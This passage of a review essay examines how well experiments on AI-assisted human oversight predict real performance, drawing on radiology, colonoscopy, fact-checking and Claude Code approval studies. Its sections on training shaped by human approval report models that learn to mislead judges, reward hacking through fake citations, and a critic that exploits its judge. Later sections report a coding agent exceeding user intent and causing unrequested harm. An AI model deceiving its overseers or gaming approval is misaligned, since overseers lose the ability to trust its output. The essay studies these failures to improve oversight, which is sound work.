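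Prior knowledge is the main reason to expect a difference. A contract lawyer would probably answer the contract-law questions in that experiment quite well alone, and so would gain less from a correct AI answer and be more likely to notice a wrong one. Law students might know the rules but have little practice applying them. An experiment with only one of these groups can't show how the benefit changes with knowledge.

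A panel with mixed experience doesn't automatically solve this. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, had 17 readers: four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents still in training. An average over all 17 mostly describes residents and senior radiologists, so a hospital where consultants read the mammograms would need separate results for consultants.

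Researchers also usually sample very few tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. At identifying birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI again got 73%, and people with the AI got 90%. People with the AI were therefore four points less accurate than the AI alone on reviews, but 17 points more accurate on birds. A study that used only hotel reviews would have missed the second result, however many people it tested.

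### Choosing the comparison

Researchers can compare an assisted person with an unassisted one, the AI system alone, a policy of always accepting the AI's answer, or a second person. The unassisted person is the natural comparison when the law requires a human decision and the only question is whether to provide an aid. Comparison with the AI alone matters when an organisation could do without the person.

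A judge who accepts every answer from the AI usually scores the same as the AI alone. But in consultancy experiments that assign the AI the wrong answer half the time, that judge is right only half the time. Another judge can therefore beat this deference baseline and still be far less accurate than the AI would be by itself.

Whether assistance succeeded in the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues depends on the comparison. Participants with assistance scored 71%, which was 16 points higher than they scored alone but four points lower than they would have scored by always deferring to the model. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that assisted people would beat the model.

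The published figures imply that participants corrected 72 of the AI's 192 wrong answers but replaced about 100 of its 576 right answers with wrong ones. At those rates, they would have been more accurate than any AI that was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

Their rejections would still have been useful as flags for a second check. An expert who received all the rejected answers would have seen 72 wrong ones among about 175, compared with about 44 in a random selection of the same size. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about medicine and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes.

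A second person is the right comparison for an AI aid where two people already check each case, as in British breast screening. The comparison is also useful elsewhere, because combining several people's answers can raise accuracy without any AI, as majority votes did in the Gemini experiment. An aid that gave one person the same gain would be worth buying only if it cost less than the extra people.

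The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues shows how much the comparison matters in general. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation, with a small correction. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

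The second result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If they are right, this is a problem for scalable oversight, in which the AI is by definition better at the task.

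Results varied a lot around these averages, and the review could not fully account for uncertainty from the choice of cases. Some experiments tested people on 500 images and others on as few as 15, but the researchers weighted results only by how much they varied across participants. They also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. They found none in the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or AI.

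Almost none of those experiments appear in the team's newer analysis, which covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. This doesn't show that expertise makes people better at using AI, because the 2024 review found no clear difference between types of participant, and experiments with crowd workers may also use different tasks.

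Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured how the AI performed alone. The other 397 can show whether AI helped people, but can't be used to tell if people improved on the AI.

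## How judging in a laboratory differs from judging at work

People may judge the same cases better or worse in a test than at work. David Gur's group tested for this difference in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, their decisions about which women to recall were better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic.

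An aid can help people more in the laboratory if they do worse there without it. Suppose an aid helps a person catch a fixed share, *q*, of the problems they would otherwise miss. If the person catches a share *c* of all problems alone, the aid raises that share by *q*(1 − *c*). With *q* at 40%, the aid adds 12 percentage points if the person catches 70% alone in the laboratory, but only six if the same person catches 85% alone at work.

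Jain and colleagues found that an aid stopped clearly helping raters as they improved. When they returned to the same pool of raters, who had gained more practice, unaided accuracy on the Gemini sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations that had helped before no longer made a clear difference on the sentences where the AI rater was unsure. Showing people the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

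### Why comparisons of clinic and laboratory disagree

Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, which seems to contradict Gur. If Evans and colleagues are right, laboratory studies understate the benefit of an aid because radiologists there miss fewer cancers that it could help them catch.

Both results can be true, because a person can catch more cancers and still perform worse overall. For example, a radiologist might catch 75% of cancers with a 10% false alarm rate in the clinic, and 82% with a 25% false alarm rate in the laboratory. *d′* would then be about 2.0 in the clinic but 1.6 in the laboratory. A test with many cancers encourages this kind of shift. This explanation doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Evans's radiologists may also have discriminated better in the laboratory, though the evidence for that was weak.

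The radiologists in Gur's study also had different information in the two settings. They had CAD in the clinic but not in the laboratory, according to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) in *Screening Mammography*. CAD had little effect in the large field studies, so this difference probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Soh and colleagues tried to give readers the same information in the test as in the clinic. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread up to 200 mammograms they had reported between one and five years earlier. They performed somewhat better in the test than in the clinic, apparently because they caught more cancers. However, the researchers had aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed. A reader with that mix had caught exactly 50% of them in the clinic, a rate that almost any second reading would beat. When five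 other readers judged one of these sets, their median catch rate was 70%. The study is therefore weak evidence that a test makes people more alert.

The study is better evidence of how closely test decisions match clinical ones. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which for two sets of ratings is 0.5 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they rank the cases identically. Agreement with the original clinical reports was 0.72 when readers took the test in their usual reading rooms and 0.73 in a laboratory, so the room hardly mattered. When the same people read the same images twice in the laboratory, their two readings agreed only slightly better, at 0.77. Most of the disagreement between clinic and test was therefore probably ordinary inconsistency from one reading to the next.

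A test can still be a poor predictor of how an individual performs at work. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 radiologists' test results with their records in practice. The rank correlation between the share of cancers they caught on the test and the share they caught in practice was 0.46 for test sets with 15 cancers among about 110 cases, and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers.

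Chance explains some of the weakness of the correlation, because a catch rate based on 15 cancers is very imprecise. But the correlation got weaker when the number of cancers doubled, which should have made the test more precise. This fits the idea that people judge more as they do at work when problems are rarer, although only about half of the radiologists took the sets with 30 cancers. An organisation that uses such a test to choose its overseers could easily choose the wrong ones.

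### What a laboratory removes and adds

In a laboratory study, nobody's health depends on the participants' answers. Participants may therefore search less carefully on their own, which would exaggerate an aid's benefit, or accept its mistakes more readily, which would understate it. There is little direct evidence for either effect. Recchia and colleagues found that a £6 bonus made no clear difference, but £6 is a much smaller stake than a patient's health.

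Clinics also have to limit false alarms. Soh and colleagues cite Australian standards that clinics should recall no more than about 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. An aid that prompts more recalls can help readers catch more cancers in a laboratory study, where recalls have no consequences, but a clinic already at its limit would have to give up other recalls to follow the aid's advice.

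At work, an overseer can often consult colleagues, which can increase or reduce the benefit of an aid depending on how accurate everyone is. If three people judge independently, each with accuracy *p*, and the majority decides, the group's accuracy is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When an aid raises each person from 65% to 70%, the group rises from about 72% to 78%, which is more than the individual gain. When it raises each person from 90% to 95%, the group rises only from about 97% to 99%. A test of people working alone would therefore understate the aid's benefit to the group in the first case and overstate it in the second.

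The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues fit the first case. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, a gain of about 20 points. Single judges gained 16 points, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

Laboratory readers may also lack earlier records. In Soh's study, agreement with the clinic fell to 0.69 when readers could not see a woman's previous mammograms. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that earlier mammograms reduce false alarms without changing the share of cancers caught. But the evidence is patchy, as only seven of the 15 studies found by the review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?* examined both outcomes. If the pattern holds, a test without earlier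 images inflates the benefit of an aid that reassures people about sound cases, because the old images would have provided some of that reassurance in the clinic.

Laboratory tests with generous time limits probably understate the value of an aid that finds relevant evidence quickly, because people miss more when they are hurried. But hurried people also have less time to check the aid, so they may follow more of its mistakes. Other work waiting to be done should have the same two effects. Comparisons like Gur's can't isolate the effect of waiting work, because other parts of the setting change too.

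People who know that researchers are scoring them probably try harder. Extra effort improves their performance without the aid, which shrinks the aid's measured benefit. But it also makes them check the aid's output more carefully, so the aid looks safer than it would be at work. Soh and colleagues could not rule out that scrutiny had raised their readers' catch rates. Evans's comparison can't isolate the effect of scrutiny because prevalence also changed.

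### AI help with default judgments

A laboratory baseline can be far from the real one, as a recent legal experiment shows. When someone who is sued doesn't respond, a court can rule for the other side by default. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County check requests for these default judgments in debt-collection cases, spending an average of about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an AI system that Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built to help the staff. For each legal requirement, the system recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passages from the case file.

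The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and then gave each 12 cases to review, with or without the system. Each group produced 204 case reviews. Students with the system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

The table covers only defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late. The court's row comes from a random sample of 92 requests, and the students' counts are calculated from the published rates.

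| | Defective cases rejected | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The court | 0 of 6 | 0 of 86 |
| Students alone | 8 of 11 | about 35 of 193 |
| Students with the AI system | 9 of 11 | about 17 of 193 |

The court let every defective case through, while students working alone stopped most of them. For these defects, the system mainly helped by halving the number of sound cases that students wrongly rejected. The court wrongly rejected no sound cases in the sample, so the system could not have improved its record there. The court needs to catch more defective cases, but the study found a difference of one case between students with and without the system. The system helped more with a less serious defect, requests for too much money. Students alone caught 11 of 18 such requests, and students with the system caught 17.

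Worledge and colleagues suggest two reasons why the students rejected so many more cases than the court. The students worked through an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, and they had up to ten minutes per case. Serious defects were about as common in the experiment as in the court's own cases, so a higher defect rate does not explain the difference. Expectations may also have contributed, since the students had just practised on both acceptable and unacceptable cases, whereas court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of real ones.

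The court might benefit more than the students did because it starts from zero, or less if staff who are used to granting requests dismiss the system's warnings. A checklist and six more minutes per case might produce much of the improvement without any AI. Both groups of students had the checklist and the extra time, so comparing the groups cannot show how much these contributed. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

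### Planted and natural errors

Errors in a test can also differ from errors at work. Researchers often plant errors so that they know where each one is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared planted and natural errors in tests of CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for criticising code.

In one study, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. For natural errors, the researchers used answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. The planted bugs were more severe than the natural errors. They were also harder to find, as one would expect, because somebody had already found the natural errors. Neither set represents the natural errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones people most need help with.

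CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Its lead on natural bugs was smaller, though measured differently. Raters preferred its critiques to those of unaided people in 63% of comparisons, and preferred critiques by people using CriticGPT in 60%. People using CriticGPT also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

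The researchers also trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Its basic version, which lacked a search step that produced longer critiques, could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. Testing it only on planted bugs would have overstated its advantage.

To find natural errors that people had missed, McAleese's group also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Contractors reviewed the flagged answers again with the critiques, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the critic had found something serious. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This is encouraging, but the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and some critiques may have persuaded contractors of faults that weren't there.

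The results were worse for difficult competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two AI-written programs was correct, without running either, and the critiques did not clearly help. The wrong programs contained natural errors that were too subtle for the critic to catch. McAleese and colleagues also warn that most of the code in their main tests was short and standalone, whereas a real bug may be spread over many lines.

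A more expensive method is to have specialists check every output in a sample of ordinary outputs, as Jain's group did with Gemini's sentences. The sample doesn't depend on which errors someone chose to plant, and it isn't biased towards errors that somebody has already noticed. However, this method still misses any errors that the specialists miss.

### Errors that training has shaped

Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so these systems can adapt to the people who judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training therefore doesn't penalise errors that raters overlook, and it reinforces errors that make an answer look better. Tumours don't adapt to radiologists in this way. Screening removes the obvious cancers first, but it doesn't make the next woman's cancer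 harder to detect.

Invented citations are a simple example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that somebody has to check the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that rating processes skip this laborious step. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Training a model on human approval can lower the share of its errors that people catch, even if the training creates no new errors. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of easy errors, which people catch 80% of the time, and hard errors, which they catch 20% of the time. Each round of training removes errors in proportion to how often people catch them.

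| Per 1,000 answers | Easy errors | Hard errors | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| After one round | 10 | 40 | 32% | 34 |
| After two rounds | 2 | 32 | 24% | 26 |

The overseers are as skilled as they were at the start, but their catch rate has halved. A laboratory study that used the original model's errors would still find a 50% catch rate. The problem is fairly mild in this version, because people also miss fewer errors in total. It becomes serious if training adds hard-to-catch errors because they get approved.

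Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this happens with people. The judges had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the model had not become better at the tasks. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness improved but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

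That evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. The effect therefore remains plausible, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how large it is.

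Better evidence comes from an experiment that used an AI judge instead of people, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answers. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the researchers never changed it. The decline came sooner with an even weaker judge. People have different weaknesses from a small language model, so the speed of the decline may differ with human judges.

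Adding a critic that argued against each answer largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, and it held up through much more training. But the critic was also trained to persuade the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining some real faults properly. Unlike CAD software, which made false marks but never learned to exploit its users, an aid trained this way can learn to exploit the overseer too.

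## What happens to reliance on the aid over long use

Over months of use, an overseer may come to trust the aid more, learn where it fails, or become good enough at the task not to need it. "Over-reliance" covers several problems, and researchers need a different comparison to measure each one.

| Problem | What researchers have to compare | Can one session show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong prompt | Cases with a wrong prompt and the same cases without it | Yes |
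| Missing a problem the aid did not mark | Unmarked problems, with and without the aid | Yes, with enough of them |
| Declining attention within a session | Catch rates early and late in the session | Yes, if the session is long |
| Growing trust over months | The same people's decisions over months of use | No |
| Loss of skill | Unaided performance before and after long use | No |

In many reader studies, readers first use the aid in a short practice session, so their trust in it is mostly a guess. A radiologist who has used the same software on 10,000 mammograms has a much better basis for trusting or ignoring it.

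### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Radiologists can start to follow bad advice after brief exposure to an aid. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

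The opposite problem, missing what the aid doesn't mark, was more serious in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026). Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

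On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median catch rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also searched these images a little less actively with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, however, readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so when they could see the AI's three prompts, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them, even though they came with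 marks.

Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also raise specificity on normal mammograms and lower the catch rate on cancers. Every reader worked without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

The net effect of such an aid depends on how often it misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors, so the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test (35%) and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases. Suppose the AI misses a share *m* of cancers, and that using it lowers readers' catch rate by 32 percentage points on those cancers and raises it by *g* points on the cancers it marks. The aid then raises the overall catch rate only if (1 − *m*)*g* is greater than 32*m*. This requires *g* to be above 17 points if the AI misses 35% of cancers, while four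 points would be enough if it misses 10%.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different mix of cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and achieved a higher area under the ROC curve with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the radiologists spent more time on the areas that the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Searching unmarked areas less can therefore improve average accuracy, even if it makes people miss more of the cancers that the AI overlooks.

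Lowering the AI's threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would add prompts. In Taib's study, the median reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more.

Taib's readers had little experience with AI, and more experience could help or hurt. They might learn which cancers the software tends to miss. But Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), warns that people used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. Lehman's results for older CAD did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year, but this offers only weak guidance because those radiologists had good reason to ignore most marks from the start.

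### When practice makes the aid unnecessary

The repeated experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that their best aid stopped helping because raters got better without it as they gained practice. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was unsure, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round of experiments to 74.1% in the third, which was about as accurate as people with search results and quotations had been before.

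The AI rater's full output made no clear difference overall in the second round, but in the third round, people who saw it got only 70.0% right. Without the confidence score, the output made no clear difference on these sentences.

The harm probably grew because deferring to the AI lowers people's accuracy more as their own judgement improves. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Accepting its verdict on a random 30% of them would lower a person's score by about two percentage points if they would otherwise score 67.3%, and by about four if they would otherwise score 74.1%. In the second round, useful evidence in the output may have made up for the smaller loss.

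Paying people more for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues doubled people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI rater got wrong, unaided people's accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. But people who saw the AI rater's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unaided people with the same bonus.

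The third round had an average of 471 people in each of four groups. However, the researchers compared successive groups from the same pool and did not follow individuals, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters leaving. The people who stayed had also done fact-checking work for other teams, and could join more than one group in the third round. Some of the unaided people may therefore have learned how to check a sentence by watching the aid do it, which would shrink the aid's measured benefit.

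Still, people who oversee AI systems as a job will usually have more practice than participants in a one-hour experiment. If the pattern holds, tests on beginners overstate how much the aid will help these workers, and may miss harm from an aid that gives verdicts.

### Do people lose skill when they use an aid?

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Its quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, and the date of each examination determined whether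 the software was on or off.

The researchers compared about three months before each centre introduced the software with about three months after, leaving out the centre's first 100 examinations with it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
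| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software was 6.0 percentage points lower after the doctors had started using it than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points lower). Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect randomised trials. A trial that compared detection with and without the software only after its introduction would report a gain of 2.9 points, although detection with the software was no better than before it was introduced.

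This would be a serious problem for oversight experiments too. If people in the unaided group use the aid in the rest of their work, a trial can show a benefit partly because the aid has made them worse at working without it. Margaret Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the idea is hard to support without knowing whether doctors in each earlier trial's unaided group had used the software.

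The Polish result may also have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients in the two periods may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have examined each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on the length of examinations.

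The drop was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The rate of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why software would affect women's skill more, so a few doctors or an unusual group of patients may have driven the result. Some of the drop could be regression to the mean, since the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops.

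Even if the software caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would be unlikely to change much in skill over a few months for unrelated reasons. The same argument makes it unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas after a few months with the software. A loss of effort or attention seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused. Doctors might recover from that quickly if they stopped using the software permanently.

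A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with it in 2025, reports that the researchers followed doctors at one centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in examinations without the software. Doctors who started with lower rates showed no clear change. The editorial presents this as reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors might also have improved over three years without any AI, so the result is better evidence against a large loss of skill than for learning from the software.

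*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found larger and more advanced growths more often without the software, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. A difference between the patient groups seems at least as likely, because distraction alone could explain the gap only if doctors using the software missed more than half of all invasive cancers.

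Comparing hospitals that have the aid with hospitals that don't avoids the problem of a control group whose doctors also use the aid. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. It compared 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected facilities that had received AI devices with 547 doctors at 97 control facilities. Adenoma detection was higher with the devices, whatever the doctors' skill level. This is good evidence that colonoscopy software can help in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show how those doctors would do if the devices were taken away.

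### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. The user then oversees a system that is nearly always harmless while trying to get other work done.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

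The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

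In one way, this was a more realistic test than most experiments on overseeing AI. Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary requests, whereas judges in consultancy experiments face a wrong answer half the time. Those judges also know that their job is to evaluate an answer, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task and the approval requests interrupted them. This probably explains much of the low catch rate.

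In other ways, the test was less realistic. The testers did not own the code, and deleting a file in a test environment does no harm. Developers may read more carefully when their own production database is at risk. Jain's bonus experiment suggests that higher stakes don't always reduce over-reliance, but losing a database is very different from missing a bonus. However, the catch rate could also be lower at work, because people probably take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

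Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated check the default for many users. It built the check to block destructive commands, so clearly dangerous commands are a favourable test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test, in which an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote there that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommended such review in its August announcement.

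The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The safety systems may also have flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, which would lower the share of serious ones without making auto mode safer.

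### Why the testers caught less later on

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Anthropic presents the decline as a weakness of manual review, but it has at least three possible explanations.

The testers may have become tired or bored and stopped reading. They may also have learned that the requests were safe. If someone starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next command is dangerous as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones, which is one in seven after five and one in 52 after 50.

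Whether it makes sense to stop reading commands depends on how much harm a dangerous one could do. Suppose reading a command takes ten seconds and always reveals any danger. After 50 harmless requests, the next one is worth reading if a dangerous command would take more than about nine minutes to put right. After 10,000 harmless requests, that threshold rises to about 28 hours. An experienced developer could therefore reasonably approve most commands at a glance, but should still read one that might delete a production database. Testers with nothing to lose had little reason to read any commands.

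The third explanation is selection. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people, and testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. Suppose careful testers catch 40% of dangerous commands and quick ones catch 3%, however many requests they have already seen. The catch rate would fall from 17% to 5% if careful testers made up 38% of the early group and 5% of the late group, even if no individual became less attentive. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because that is a large change in the mix of testers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, which would help to rule out selection.

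The experiment cannot show whether the catch rate fell because testers got tired or because they learned to expect safe commands. Adding a break in the middle of the session would help, because tired testers should recover after it and the others should not. But even the early catch rate was only 17%. If every tester had done that well, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so a decline in attention during the session cannot explain most of the failure.

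### What experienced users do

In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this rate doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. They could be carefully rejecting the 3% that deserve it, or carelessly approving many that should be rejected. Since most commands are routine, most approvals are probably right.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and rejecting it early can save a lot of work. But plans are also more likely to need changes, because a harmless plan may still not be what the user wanted. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show how much more.

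Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often let commands run unchecked rather than review them carefully.

The closest thing to evidence on how trust changes over months is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both differences to users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

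This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. However, someone who approves each command can stop a bad one by rejecting it, whereas someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users stopped fewer actions overall. Also, people who dislike the agent tend to stop using it, so experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

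Some of the growing trust may be justified, because a better agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To tell justified trust from complacency, researchers would also need to know how many of the agent's mistakes users let through. The interruption rate doesn't show this, because a request to change the colour of a button counts the same as a command to stop deleting files.

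## What human uplift trials show about moving from tests to real tasks

Human uplift trials, like tests of oversight aids, matter mainly for what they predict about people outside the test. Companies and governments use the results to judge benefits and risks, such as whether a new model would let an untrained person do dangerous biology.

When a company uses an uplift trial to decide whether to release a model, a trial too small to detect a real dangerous effect may lead it to release a model that it should have held back. In a trial of a mammography aid, the same mistake may mean that a hospital misses out on a useful product.

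### Two biology studies with different answers

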